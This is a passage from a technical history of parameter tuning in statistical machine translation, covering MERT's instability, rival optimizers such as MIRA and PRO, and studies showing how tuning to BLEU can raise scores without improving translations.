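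The concern is clearest for features that apply only to certain phrases. Each of Och's eight features has a value for nearly every candidate translation, so all 640 sentences help to set its weight. Researchers could also give each phrase pair its own feature, with a weight that makes the system use that pair more or less often. If a pair appeared in the candidates for only one development sentence, its weight would depend entirely on that sentence, and a pair that appeared in none would get no useful weight.

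Neubig and Watanabe call the first kind of feature dense and the second kind sparse. They report that sparse features can greatly improve translation if the tuning works well, but that a small development set is often not enough to tune them. Researchers commonly tune on a larger held-out part of the training text, or tune the sparse features first and then combine them into a few dense ones for a final round of tuning. By 2016, no method had been widely shown to set millions of weights reliably.

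## Adoption, instability and rival optimizers, 2004 to 2014

Other groups soon tried tuning their own systems directly to a metric. In *Minimum Error Training of Log-Linear Translation Models* (2004), Cettolo and Federico tuned a Chinese–English system to BLEU with the simplex method, a general search procedure that needs no gradient, instead of Och's line search. They retranslated the whole development set at each step instead of using N-best lists. Each step took about seven minutes on 12 processors, and reaching a solution took about 100 steps.

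Tuning raised BLEU over equal weights from 18.0 to 18.5 on news and from 42.1 to 46.1 on travel phrases. Cettolo and Federico noted that these relative gains of 2.8% and 9.6% were much smaller than Och's, although Och had a different baseline and search method. They also tuned the travel system on the test set itself to estimate the most that any weights could achieve. That gave a gain of 12.8%, so tuning on separate sentences captured about three-quarters of the possible improvement.

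They pointed out that tuning could also raise BLEU just by making the decoder search longer. Their decoder dropped any partial translation that scored too far below the best one. Halving every weight keeps the candidates in the same order but halves the gaps between their scores, so the decoder drops fewer of them and searches longer. To keep the optimizer from raising BLEU this way, they started from weights at which the decoder already dropped so few partial translations that a longer search made no real difference.

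Och's version was easy to adopt because the Moses toolkit came with a MERT program. Cer and colleagues traced that program to a package by David Chiang and a search script by Philipp Koehn. In 2009 Bertoldi and colleagues wrote a cleaner replacement that could also run largely on its own.

Neubig and Watanabe counted how often teams used each optimizer at the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where research groups translate the same test sets and people judge the results. In 2011, 80% of the systems used MERT and 17% used no optimizer. Companies seldom disclosed how they tuned their systems, so these figures mainly describe research systems.

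### Why repeated tuning runs disagree

Och's line search is exact along one line, but the full procedure starts from random points, and each round's candidate lists depend on the previous round's weights. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different weights and translations.

Foster and Kuhn (2009), in *Stabilizing Minimum Error Rate Training*, measured how much MERT's results vary with the random seed in Chinese–English translation. They tuned two systems, one with five features and one with 20, on each of two development sets, of 1,506 and 2,080 sentences. For each combination they ran MERT ten times, changing only the seed, and scored all the results on the NIST test sets from 2004 and 2006.

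| Features | Development sentences | Average BLEU, 2004 test | Best minus worst run | Average BLEU, 2006 test | Best minus worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,506 | 31.17 | 1.09 | 26.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2,080 | 31.44 | 0.22 | 27.38 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1,506 | 33.03 | 1.09 | 29.22 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 2,080 | 33.37 | 1.49 | 29.61 | 2.14 |

The best and worst runs of the 20-feature system differed by 1.4 points on average, while a difference as small as 0.35 points would pass a standard significance test on these test sets. A researcher could therefore add a useless feature, tune again and see a statistically significant gain, or discard a useful feature because MERT had failed to find good weights for it.

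Some runs did worse because they never found good weights even for the development set. Repeated decoding corrects weights that score well on the candidate lists but work badly in the decoder, but it can't recover weights that would work well in the decoder but score badly on the lists. The search never tries those weights, so the decoder never produces the translations that would show their value. In the worst run that Foster and Kuhn examined, the score on the lists kept rising while tuning settled on weights that worked poorly in the decoder.

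Other runs did well on the development set but not on new text. With the smaller development set and 20 features, the rank correlation between development scores and 2006 test scores was only 0.07. Scores on the two test sets correlated with each other at 0.73 or more, so some weights were better than others on new text in general, but the development score did not reliably show which ones. Och had warned about this overfitting, and it appeared with 20 weights and more than a thousand sentences.

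A simple remedy was to run MERT ten times and keep the weights that scored best on a second held-out set. This raised BLEU on the other test set by 0.37 to 0.69 points over the average run, compared with only about 0.26 from choosing by the development score. Foster and Kuhn also changed the procedure so that early rounds favored weights that scored well but were far from those already tried. They reported that their changes to MERT improved stability and test scores.

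### Better searches and smoother objectives

Two studies from the previous year had tried to improve the search. Moore and Quirk tuned an English–French system with eight features on 2,000 sentences. BLEU on separate test sentences rose from 31.12 with one starting point per round to 32.02 with 20, but tuning took more than three times as long, at 12,690 seconds.

Spending the extra time on longer candidate lists was less reliable. With one starting point, lists of 200 candidates instead of 100 raised BLEU to 31.83, but lists of 300 brought it back down to 31.16. The drop has no obvious cause, so it is probably the kind of chance variation that Foster and Kuhn later measured.

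Moore and Quirk also noticed that a random starting point with a very low score rarely led to a good result. They replaced independent random points with a random walk from the last optimum, changing all the weights slightly at each step. The walk always accepted a step that raised BLEU, sometimes accepted one that lowered it, and never went more than half a point below its starting score. This gave a BLEU score of 32.13 in 8,458 seconds. They then removed every candidate that had never ranked first during the first search, before starting the random restarts. This cut the final lists by 92% and the time to 4,556 seconds, with a BLEU score of 32.17. The time savings are clear, but the BLEU differences of 0.1 between versions are too small to rank them.

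Cer and colleagues compared ways of choosing search directions on a Chinese–English system. Powell's method and the simpler Moses routine performed about equally well. Random directions, each changing all the weights together, did better than both, scoring 31.75 and 30.19 on two test sets against 30.78 and 29.58 for the Moses routine. They also gave a higher development score, so the search was finding better optima.

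They also tried to keep MERT away from isolated peaks, like their hypothetical one at 39.1, by scoring each interval on the search line together with its neighbors. Suppose the peak's neighbors score 9 and 8, while three intervals in a broader region score 38.8, 39.0 and 38.9. Averaging over three intervals gives the peak 18.7 and the broader region 38.9, so the search chooses the region. Taking the worst of the three scores gives 8 and 38.8, which leads to the same choice.

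On the first test set, averaging over three intervals raised the score of the Moses routine from 30.78 to 31.68 and that of Powell's method from 30.69 to 31.41. It did not reliably improve the results of random directions any further, and averaging over seven intervals lowered their score to 29.34.

### Tuning more than once

These improvements reduced the noise but did not remove it. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) asked how often it could mislead researchers who tuned each system only once, as was usual. They compared two pairs of systems in which earlier research had favored the second system. For Chinese–English, they compared a phrase-based system with a hierarchical one, whose phrases can contain gaps that other phrases fill, and tuned each 300 times. For German–English, they compared a hierarchical system that kept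 German words whole with one that split them into parts, and tuned each 50 times.

| Language pair | Average BLEU, baseline | Average BLEU, new system | Standard deviation across tuning runs (baseline, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 48.4 | 49.9 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| German–English | 18.5 | 18.7 | 0.1, 0.2 |

The new system was better on average in both cases, but the results of individual runs overlapped. If the Chinese–English baseline got a good run and the new system a bad one, the significance test gave a p-value of 0.25, which researchers would normally read as no difference. If the baseline got the bad run and the new system the good one, the p-value was 0.0003. For German–English, the corresponding p-values were 0.95 and 0.003.

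With five runs of each system, the test almost always detected the 1.5-point difference in Chinese–English. It often missed the 0.2-point difference in German–English, and could miss it even with 50 runs. Clark and colleagues recommended tuning and testing at least three times, and more often for small effects. They suggested that researchers tended to trust only gains of more than about one BLEU point partly because they were tacitly aware of this problem. According to *Parameter Tuning*, an online guide to the literature, Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico addressed the problem in 2011 by running MERT several times and averaging the weights.

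The same caution applies to studies of which metric to tune to. If researchers tune one system to BLEU and another to TER, once each, the outputs may differ because of the metrics or because of random variation between tuning runs.

### Searching a lattice instead of a list

Some of the instability comes from the short candidate lists, which Macherey and colleagues replaced with lattices. A lattice is a graph in which each arc carries a phrase and each path from start to end gives a translation. Because paths share arcs, a small lattice can hold many translations. For example, ten positions with two possible phrases each need 20 arcs and give 1,024 translations.

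The line search can handle all of these paths without listing them. As before, each candidate's score is a straight line in the step size g, and only the lines on the upper envelope matter. The algorithm moves through the graph from start to end and keeps an envelope of partial translations at each node:

1. At a node, combine the lines that arrive along all incoming arcs and keep only their upper envelope.
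2. For each outgoing arc, add the line of that arc's phrase to every line on the envelope, and pass the result to the next node.
3. At the last node, the envelope covers every translation in the lattice.

Dropping a partial translation in step 1 is safe because every continuation adds the same line to the scores of all the partial translations at that node. Suppose three of them have the scores 3, 1 + g and 1.5 + 0.4g. The first two cross at g = 2, where both equal 3 and the third is only 2.3, so the third is never the highest. If the next phrase adds −1 + 2g, the scores become 2 + 2g, 3g and 0.5 + 2.4g. At g = 2 these are 6, 6 and 5.3, and the third is still not the highest at any g.

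Macherey and colleagues proved that the final envelope never has more segments than the lattice has arcs. In the example with 1,024 translations, the envelope has at most 11 segments. Each of their real lattices was equivalent to a list of more than two octillion (2 × 10²⁷) translations.

With the larger set of candidates, tuning reached its best result in five rounds, and the first-round collapse of 27 BLEU points shrank to less than half a point. On the NIST 2008 test sets, lattice MERT after five rounds beat N-best MERT after 25:

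| Task | N-best MERT | Lattice MERT |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 42.8 | 43.7 |
| English–Chinese | 35.1 | 37.6 |
| Chinese–English | 27.0 | 27.6 |

On the development data, only the Arabic–English score improved noticeably. For the other two tasks, lattice MERT found weights that scored about the same on that data but better on new sentences. Macherey and colleagues attributed this to the weights staying closer to their reasonable starting values. The 0.6-point gain for Chinese–English is no larger than the noise Foster and Kuhn found in some of their systems, but the gains in all three tasks make luck a less likely explanation.

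### Optimizers that do without corpus BLEU

Lattice MERT still maximizes BLEU over the whole development set. Rival methods used objectives that don't match this score exactly but are easier to optimize with many weights. Neubig and Watanabe describe three main approaches.

The margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA) updates the weights after each sentence or small batch. It picks one candidate with a high model score and few errors, and another with a high model score and many errors. It then makes the smallest change to the weights that makes the first outscore the second by at least the difference in their errors.

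Candidates A and B from the start of this history have language and translation model values of (−20, −6) and (−16, −9). With both weights at 1, A scores −26 and B scores −25. If A's error is lower by 0.2, A should lead by 0.2, so it needs to gain 1.2. A's values minus B's are (−4, 3), and dividing 1.2 by the squared length of this difference, 25, gives a step of 0.048. The new weights are 1 − 4 × 0.048 = 0.808 and 1 + 3 × 0.048 = 1.144, which give A the required lead. A cap on the step size keeps one odd sentence from moving the weights too far.

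MIRA needs an error for each sentence, which BLEU does not naturally provide. One solution is to place a candidate among the current translations of all the other sentences and compute BLEU for the whole set. Another is to keep running totals of the BLEU counts, shrink them slightly before each sentence (for example, by multiplying them by 0.99), and add the candidate's counts. MIRA therefore optimizes a margin based on an approximation of BLEU. Its results also depend on the order of the sentences, so they can still be unstable.

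Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which Hopkins and May introduced in 2011, turns tuning into a classification problem. For any two candidates, the model should give the higher score to the one with fewer errors. Candidates A and B become one training example, the feature difference (−4, 3) with the label "better", and a standard classifier learns weights that give such differences a positive score. A list of 300 candidates has 44,850 pairs, so PRO draws 5,000 pairs at random for each sentence and trains on the 50 with the largest difference in error. It uses a sentence-level score to optimize the order of all candidates, including those the system would never output. This score can also make the output too short.

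Minimum risk training minimizes the expected error, which is essentially Och's smoothed error count. It can handle many weights, but its objective still has local optima. Smith and Eisner (2006) therefore started with a very smooth version of it and gradually sharpened it until it approached the ordinary error count.

The usual version of minimum risk also works on sentence-level errors. A variant called xBLEU avoids this by computing expected counts first and then BLEU. In the earlier worked example, candidates A, B and C had probabilities of 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03 at g = 0.4 and contained 1, 3 and 2 matching four-word sequences, so the expected number of matches is 1.91. Summing these expected counts over all sentences and putting the totals into the BLEU formula gives a smooth score for the whole set.

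### Why MERT stayed at about 20 features

MERT runs a separate line search for each weight, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of weights. Standard MERT also has no regularization to penalize extreme weights, so it overfits when there are many weights. According to Neubig and Watanabe, researchers usually used MERT for up to 20 features and MIRA for up to several hundred. The few competitive systems with tens of thousands of features or more typically used the MMI objective or minimum risk, often followed by a final round of MERT.

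They also counted the optimizers used by the best WMT systems, meaning those that people rated highest for at least one language pair among systems with restricted training resources.

| Year | MERT, all systems (%) | MIRA, all (%) | Ranking, all (%) | Minimum risk, all (%) | MERT, best systems (%) | MIRA, best systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 2012 | 79 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
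| 2013 | 68 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 2014 | 63 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

MERT was still the most common choice in 2014, but MIRA had become at least as common among the best systems. This does not prove that MIRA tuned better, since teams that chose it may also have had more features or stronger component models. MERT's advantages were that it was simple and directly optimized the reported metric.

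### A recent failure with 300 sentences

Researchers still use MERT for languages with little translated text. In *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026), Dhar, Thokchom and Singh built the first translation systems for Pnar, a language of about 400,000 speakers in northeast India. They trained Moses on 9,563 sentence pairs from a local newspaper, tuned 14 weights to BLEU on 300 sentences, and tested on 371.

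| Direction | Weights | BLEU | chrF2 | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pnar–English | Untuned | 14.97 | 33.42 | 77.60 |
| Pnar–English | MERT | 12.43 | 36.86 | 95.04 |
| English–Pnar | Untuned | 10.14 | 30.98 | 86.53 |
| English–Pnar | MERT | 6.91 | 32.82 | 124.93 |

Tuning to BLEU lowered BLEU on the test set by about 2.5 and 3.2 points. It also made the output too long, which is why TER, an error rate, could exceed 100%. Only chrF2 improved. It compares character sequences and is less sensitive to length. Dhar and colleagues concluded that 300 sentences were too few to set 14 weights and that MERT had overfitted the lengths in the development set.

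The Pnar development sentences averaged 24.5 words and the test sentences 15.6, so weights that suited the first set could easily be wrong for the second. Och's experiment had a smaller length mismatch and even less training text, yet tuning clearly raised test BLEU, so a small training corpus does not by itself make MERT fail.

Dhar and colleagues found the drops statistically significant by resampling the test sentences. This accounts for an unlucky choice of test sentences but not for an unlucky tuning run, and they reported no repeated runs. Bad luck alone is less likely because scores dropped in both directions, but a few more runs would show how much of the drop came from the optimizer.

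## Higher BLEU scores without better translations, 2006 to 2016

Overfitting lowered the Pnar systems' BLEU scores on the test set. Och also worried that tuning could exploit a weakness in the metric, which raises BLEU on the test set as well as the tuning set. Between 2006 and 2016, several groups described cases in which BLEU did not match translation quality, and they explained most of these cases by specific properties of the formula.

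### Good translations with low scores

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, gave two examples in which BLEU disagreed with human judges. One came from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, where two judges scored each sentence for adequacy and fluency. The entry with the best human scores ranked sixth on BLEU. Across seven entries, Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human scores explained by a straight-line relationship with BLEU.

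| Human score | R², all seven entries | R², without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

The outlier was only partly automatic. English speakers working without the Arabic text chose among automatic translations of each phrase and edited the result. In one sentence, their version had "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference had "would boycott" and "meddling". The judges gave the sentence fours and fives, but it had about as many matches as a garbled version that they gave twos and threes, because BLEU doesn't count synonyms that are missing from the references.

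The other six entries were phrase-based systems trained on the same parallel corpus, and most were tuned to BLEU with MERT. The outlier's final wording came from people rather than from a program searching for a high BLEU score.

The other example compared Systran, a rule-based system, with two phrase-based systems on French–English text from the European Parliament. The larger phrase-based system trained on 14 to 15 million words in each language, and MERT set its weights. The smaller one trained on 1/64 of that text. Callison-Burch and colleagues chose it because its BLEU score was close to but higher than Systran's, and did not say how they set its weights. Systran has no statistical model for MERT to tune. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran far better than its BLEU score suggested.

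Both examples fit Goodhart's law, since the translations with misleadingly low scores didn't come from systems tuned to BLEU. But phrase-based systems also build their output from word sequences that human translators wrote, which could raise BLEU without any tuning. In the French–English test, the phrase-based systems were also trained on the same kind of parliamentary text as the references. The examples therefore can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the translation method.

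### Why one sentence's length affects another's score

Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008), in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, described three situations from their own work in which BLEU went wrong even when comparing versions of one system. A defender of BLEU could say its designers meant it for that purpose, not for comparing different methods. The researchers traced the failures to BLEU's lack of decomposability, meaning that the total score does not always rise when one sentence improves or fall when one gets worse.

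The brevity penalty shows the problem most clearly because it compares only total lengths. If two sentences have ten-word references and their translations have five and 15 words, BLEU applies no brevity penalty, since both totals are 20 words.

| Text scored | Reference words | Output words | Brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output alone | 10 | 5 | exp(1 − 10/5) = 0.37 |
| Long output alone | 10 | 15 | 1 |
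| Both together | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Scored alone, the short output would lose almost two-thirds of its score, but scored together, the two outputs are not penalized for length. So a system can translate only the parts of a difficult sentence that it is likely to get right, and make up the missing length in easier sentences.

The clearest absurdity involved the sign test, which checks whether a difference in BLEU is statistically significant. The test replaces a single sentence in one system's output with the other system's version, records whether BLEU rises or falls, and repeats this for every sentence. Chiang and colleagues applied it to two versions of the same system. One scored 29.6 with output 2% longer than the references, and the other scored 29.3 with output 3% shorter. By this test, each version was significantly better than the other.

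Replacing one sentence in the longer output with a shorter one brings no penalty, because the other sentences make up the length, so any gain in precision raises BLEU. Replacing one sentence in the shorter output with a longer one can also raise BLEU, because it reduces the penalty on the whole text.

### Tuning for newswire and weblogs

Tuning can exploit the same property. Chiang and colleagues ran MERT three times on an Arabic–English system, once each with a newswire development set, a weblog set and a mixture of the two. They then translated a test set containing both genres, once with the weights from the mixed set and once with separate weights for each genre.

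| Test text | BLEU, mixed weights | Length ratio | BLEU, separate weights | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

Separate weights for newswire and weblogs gave a higher BLEU score on each genre, but a score 1.1 points lower on the two combined. With the mixed weights, the length ratio, which is the number of words in the output divided by the number in the references, was too high for newswire and too low for weblogs. Newswire was much easier to translate, so its words were more likely to match the references, and having more of them raised the combined score.

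In one dataset, the weblog references had 1.52 English words for each Arabic word, against 1.3 to 1.37 for newswire. A system that uses the same number of English words per Arabic word in both genres will therefore produce too many for newswire and too few for weblogs.

This shows that BLEU can give contradictory results, but not that the mixed weights gave worse translations. Chiang and colleagues also scored the outputs with three other metrics, including METEOR, which matches word stems and synonyms as well as exact words. The mixed weights did slightly better on all three on the combined test set, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, but no human judged the output.

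### Deleting words and sentences

The third situation arose when Chiang and colleagues let a Chinese–English system delete words. They added rules that match a Chinese word and produce no English, and MERT set their weight. Some deletions are correct, because certain Chinese function words have no English counterpart, but others removed content. The system translated a headline about urban construction becoming a hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai as "become new foreign investment hotspot", omitting the subject and the place, both of which the version without deletion rules had kept.

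To test whether BLEU rewarded deletion fairly, they built a third version that could delete only whole sentences. It couldn't move information from a deleted sentence into another one, so each deletion was a pure loss to the reader.

| Deletion allowed | Input words deleted, test set (%) | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.3 | 59.2 |
| Single words | 7.7 | 40.1 | 57.9 |
| Whole sentences only | 8.6 | 39.1 | 57.2 |

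Deleting single words raised BLEU significantly. Deleting whole sentences did not change it significantly, even though the system left out more than 8% of the text. A blank sentence adds no wrong word sequences, and the other sentences can supply the missing length. If ten references have ten words each, the system can leave one sentence blank and write 11 words for each of the other nine. Its output then has 99 words against the references' 100, and BLEU's length penalty lowers the score by only 1%.

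This is close to what Och had warned of. With the weights MERT chose, the sentence-deletion version scored about as well as the ordinary one while omitting nearly a tenth of the text. The word-deletion result is less clear. Deleting words increased both the precision and the number of matching sequences of every length, so some of the gain may be real. Chiang and colleagues thought part of it was probably an artifact of BLEU, and said only human evaluation could settle the question.

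### Two repairs

Their simpler repair was a strict brevity penalty, which counts each output sentence only up to the length of its reference, so extra words in one sentence no longer make up for missing words in another. In the example with outputs of five and 15 words, the long one now counts as ten words. The total is 15 out of 20, and the penalty is exp(1 − 20/15), or 0.72, instead of 1.

With this version, called BLEU-SBP, the sign test no longer contradicted the scores, and separate weights were slightly better for each genre and for the combined test set. Sentence deletion lowered the score on the test set from 36.9 to 34.5. When Chiang and colleagues also used BLEU-SBP for tuning, the system almost entirely stopped deleting whole sentences. When it could delete single words, it deleted 5.0% of the words in the test set instead of 7.7%.

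The other repair, the 4-gram recognition rate (4-GRR), is a cross between BLEU and word error rate. It aligns the output with the reference from left to right, counts the matching sequences of one to four words, subtracts one for each inserted word, and divides by the total number of one- to four-word sequences in the reference. It scores each sentence independently and can be computed on a lattice.

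The earlier example about the Chinese delegation shows a limit of this repair. The reference has 30 sequences. The complete translation has 20 matching sequences and two insertions, so it scores 18/30, or 0.60. The fragment "will fully support the chair ." has 18 matches and no insertions, so it also scores 0.60. The metric removes the fragment's advantage on BLEU but still doesn't score the complete translation higher.

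Chiang and colleagues then compared the metrics with human judgments from the 2007 WMT evaluation, using only translations into English. These figures are rank correlations, in percent, between each metric's ranking of the systems and the judges' ranking.

| Metric | Adequacy | Fluency | Ranking of sentences | Ranking of parts of sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 68.9 | 72.1 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 67.1 |
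| METEOR | 70.1 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| 4-GRR | 72.3 | 75.5 | 74.3 | 64.2 | 71.6 |
| BLEU-SBP | 73.9 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 63.4 | 71.9 |

Both repairs did better than BLEU, but when Chiang and colleagues changed 4-GRR to reward inserted words and penalize deleted ones, its average correlation rose to 78.9%, even though a system tuned to such a metric could raise its score without limit by adding irrelevant words. They suspected that the evaluation had too few systems, and suggested including some with very short or very long output. A metric can agree well with human judges on ordinary systems and still be a bad target for tuning, because none of those systems does what the metric wrongly rewards.

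NIST made a similar point the same year when it introduced *MetricsMATR*, a competition for new translation metrics. One reason it gave was that some systems use algorithms that optimize their scores on a metric, and that these optimizations "fail in the same respects that the metrics fail". The 39 metrics in the competition included BLEU-SBP and 4-GRR.

### Short output from sentence-level BLEU

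Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) added another source of error because it tunes to the sentence-level score BLEU+1 instead of BLEU over the whole set. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated why PRO's output tends to be too short.

One cause is that smoothing, which adds one to the matches and totals, raises precision more for short output. A ten-word output with no matching four-word sequence gets a precision of 1/8 instead of 0/7, while a five-word output gets 1/3 instead of 0/2. The brevity penalty stays the same, so it no longer offsets the inflated precision. The other cause is that PRO scores each sentence separately, without measuring whether the whole output is too short.

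Nakov and colleagues tested this on Arabic–English news and on talks, averaging three tuning runs. They also swapped the objectives, giving PRO a version of BLEU that takes other sentences into account and MIRA the sentence-level score. The table shows the length ratios on the development sets.

| Method and objective | News | Talks | Talks, with development and test sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
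| PRO, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MIRA, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

PRO and MIRA both produced translations that were too short when tuned with the sentence-level score, and translations of about the right length when tuned with the corpus-level score. The choice of score was therefore the main cause of the short output. PRO's procedure probably contributed too, because its output was shorter than MIRA's with the same score.

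Adding one to the reference length as well restored the balance. On the swapped talks data, this raised the length ratio on the development set to 0.991 and BLEU on the test set from 26.45 to 27.10. But short output did not always lower BLEU. On the talks in their original order, standard PRO scored 26.34 on the test set against 25.84 for MERT, because the test references were relatively shorter than the development references.

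PRO could also fail in the opposite way. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) found that when they tuned on long sentences, overly long candidates with very low scores could dominate the training pairs and lower BLEU on the test set by several points.

These failures concern how BLEU differs from its sentence-level substitute, not how well BLEU measures translation quality. Nakov and colleagues used no human judges in their 2012 study. But the failures show how closely output follows the details of the objective used in tuning. PRO usually had a higher average sentence-level BLEU than MERT, even where its corpus-level score was lower. Output length also changes when researchers tune to metrics other than BLEU.

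### Correcting grammar by changing nothing

The most extreme result came from grammatical error correction, which researchers can treat as translation from faulty English into correct English. In *The AMU System in the CoNLL-2014 Shared Task*, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2014) trained a phrase-based system with Moses on sentences from essays by learners of English, paired with their corrections. The task's metric, M², compares the system's edits with those of human annotators, and here it gave precision twice the weight of recall.

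They tuned a baseline system first to BLEU and then to M², and split the essays so that they never tested on sentences used for tuning.

| Output | BLEU | M² |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned system | 85.52 | 14.02 |
| Tuned to BLEU | 88.31 | 1.27 |
| Tuned to M² | 87.76 | 15.43 |
| Original essays, unchanged | 89.51 | 0.00 |

Tuning to BLEU raised the BLEU score by 2.8 points but almost eliminated useful corrections. The essays with their errors left in had the highest BLEU score. Most of their words were already correct, so they shared most of their word sequences with the corrected versions, while the weak system introduced more errors than it fixed.

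For example, suppose a ten-word sentence has one wrong word, in fifth place. Its BLEU score is 0.66. Correcting the word raises the score to 1, but wrongly changing the eighth word instead lowers it to 0.35. The gain and the loss are about equal, so a system that is wrong more often than right scores best by making no changes. MERT found weights that disabled nearly all corrections.

In *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz reported that systems with better training data did not collapse in this way when tuned to BLEU, but still did worse than they could have. Over five runs, a plain system tuned to BLEU scored between 35.2 and 38.4 on M². Tuning to M² and averaging the weights of five runs gave 40.7. The damage therefore depends on the system as well as the metric, since tuning to BLEU does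 less harm when most of the system's changes are good.

A grammar corrector that makes no corrections is useless, so no human judges are needed to show that quality fell in this case. The case is weaker evidence about translation, because BLEU was not designed for grammar correction, and a translation system that copied the source sentence would score close to zero.

### Raising BLEU directly

*Climbing Mount BLEU* (2016) shows how far BLEU can rise while translation quality falls. Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann started from the output of a German–English Moses system and changed it at random, one step at a time. Each step could replace a phrase, move phrases or divide the sentence into phrases differently. They kept a change only if it raised the document's BLEU score against the reference translations.

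The average BLEU score over 52 documents rose from 19.3 to 50.4. Smith and colleagues then compared 100 sentences from before and after the search without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version in 23, and found the two equal in 18. Sentences that got worse often got much worse. One sentence about measures that undermine American democracy ended with "partially undermine the american", which matched the reference but left out the rest of the phrase.

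MERT can't go this far. It sets a few weights and can't edit individual sentences, so it reaches only translations that the translation and language models already score highly. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the scores from those models fell as BLEU rose, so an ordinary decoder would have rejected the translations that the search found. The component models therefore limit how much tuning can exploit BLEU, though it can do so more in systems with more weights or with rules such as the ones for deleting words.

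### How typical these cases are

Researchers report surprising failures more often than ordinary successes, so these cases can't show how often BLEU misleads. Callison-Burch and colleagues studied the 2005 result because they found it startling. Among the six automatic systems in the same evaluation, BLEU scores agreed well with the judges' scores, even though most of the systems were tuned to BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tuning feature weights as long as no one had proposed a better metric. In Och and Ney's 2002 experiment, each gain in BLEU also came with better scores from a human examiner.

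*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) provides the broadest evidence, covering 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to check translation systems during development, but not to evaluate individual texts, test scientific hypotheses or judge other kinds of generated language. The grammar result falls outside the supported use. Tuning is part of development but doesn't fit the supported use well, because a tuning program checks thousands of versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score.

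In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), four evaluators rated translations into English from Dinka, Eritrean Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi, and BLEU correlated with their ratings at 0.94 across seven sets of output. But the 2022 WMT study of metrics, cited in *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), found that metrics based on overlapping words correlate poorly with human ratings. Both results can be right. Translations from Hindi and from Dinka, which has far less text to learn from, probably differ a great deal in quality, and any metric can detect large differences more easily than small ones between similar systems.

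Some researchers have measured progress without automatic metrics, as Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) did in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* with a large crowd-sourced evaluation. A high correlation between BLEU and human judgments across systems that were all tuned to BLEU can't show whether tuning to another metric would have given better translations. Testing this requires people to compare translations from several versions of one system, each tuned to a different metric.

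## First comparisons of tuning metrics, 2008 to 2010

By 2008, researchers had several metrics that agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. MERT could tune a system to any of them, and Och had hoped that a better metric would lead directly to better translation. In a large comparison published in 2010, Cer and colleagues named possible problems with tuning to a new metric. Tuning might exploit a weakness in the metric, and the metric might be harder to optimize than BLEU, lead to more overfitting, or be too slow, since tuning has to score many thousands of candidates.

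Koehn (2011), in *What is a Better Translation?*, listed "correct" and "tunable" as separate goals for a metric. A correct metric gives better systems higher scores, and a tunable one can be used to optimize a system automatically.

### METEOR

METEOR, which dates from 2004, was the best-known attempt to fix BLEU's weaknesses. The program pairs each word of the output with at most one word of the reference (Lavie and Agarwal, *Meteor*, 2007). It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms listed in the lexical database WordNet. If several pairings match equally many words, it uses the one that changes the word order least.

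Suppose m words match, and the output has t words and the reference r words. Precision P is m/t, and recall R is m/r. METEOR combines them as follows:

F = P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R)

penalty = γ × (c/m)^β

METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

Here c is the number of chunks, the unbroken runs of matched words that appear in the same order in both sentences. More chunks mean the word order differs more. The parameter α sets the balance between precision and recall, so F equals precision when α is 0 and recall when α is 1.

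In the earlier example about the Chinese delegation, the complete translation has ten words and the reference has nine. Eight words match, in three chunks: "the", "delegation" and "will fully support the chair ." With α = 0.8, β = 2.5 and γ = 0.4, the standard English settings in 2010, F is 0.870, the penalty is 0.034 and the score is 0.840. The fragment "will fully support the chair .", which BLEU had scored higher than the complete translation, scores only 0.711 because its missing words lower recall.

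But a high α makes extra words cheap. Suppose a reference has ten words. Output A has eight words, all of which match, and output B has 14 words, nine of which match. Ignoring the penalty for word order, their scores are:

| α | Output A (8 words, 8 match) | Output B (14 words, 9 match) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.95 | 0.808 | 0.882 |

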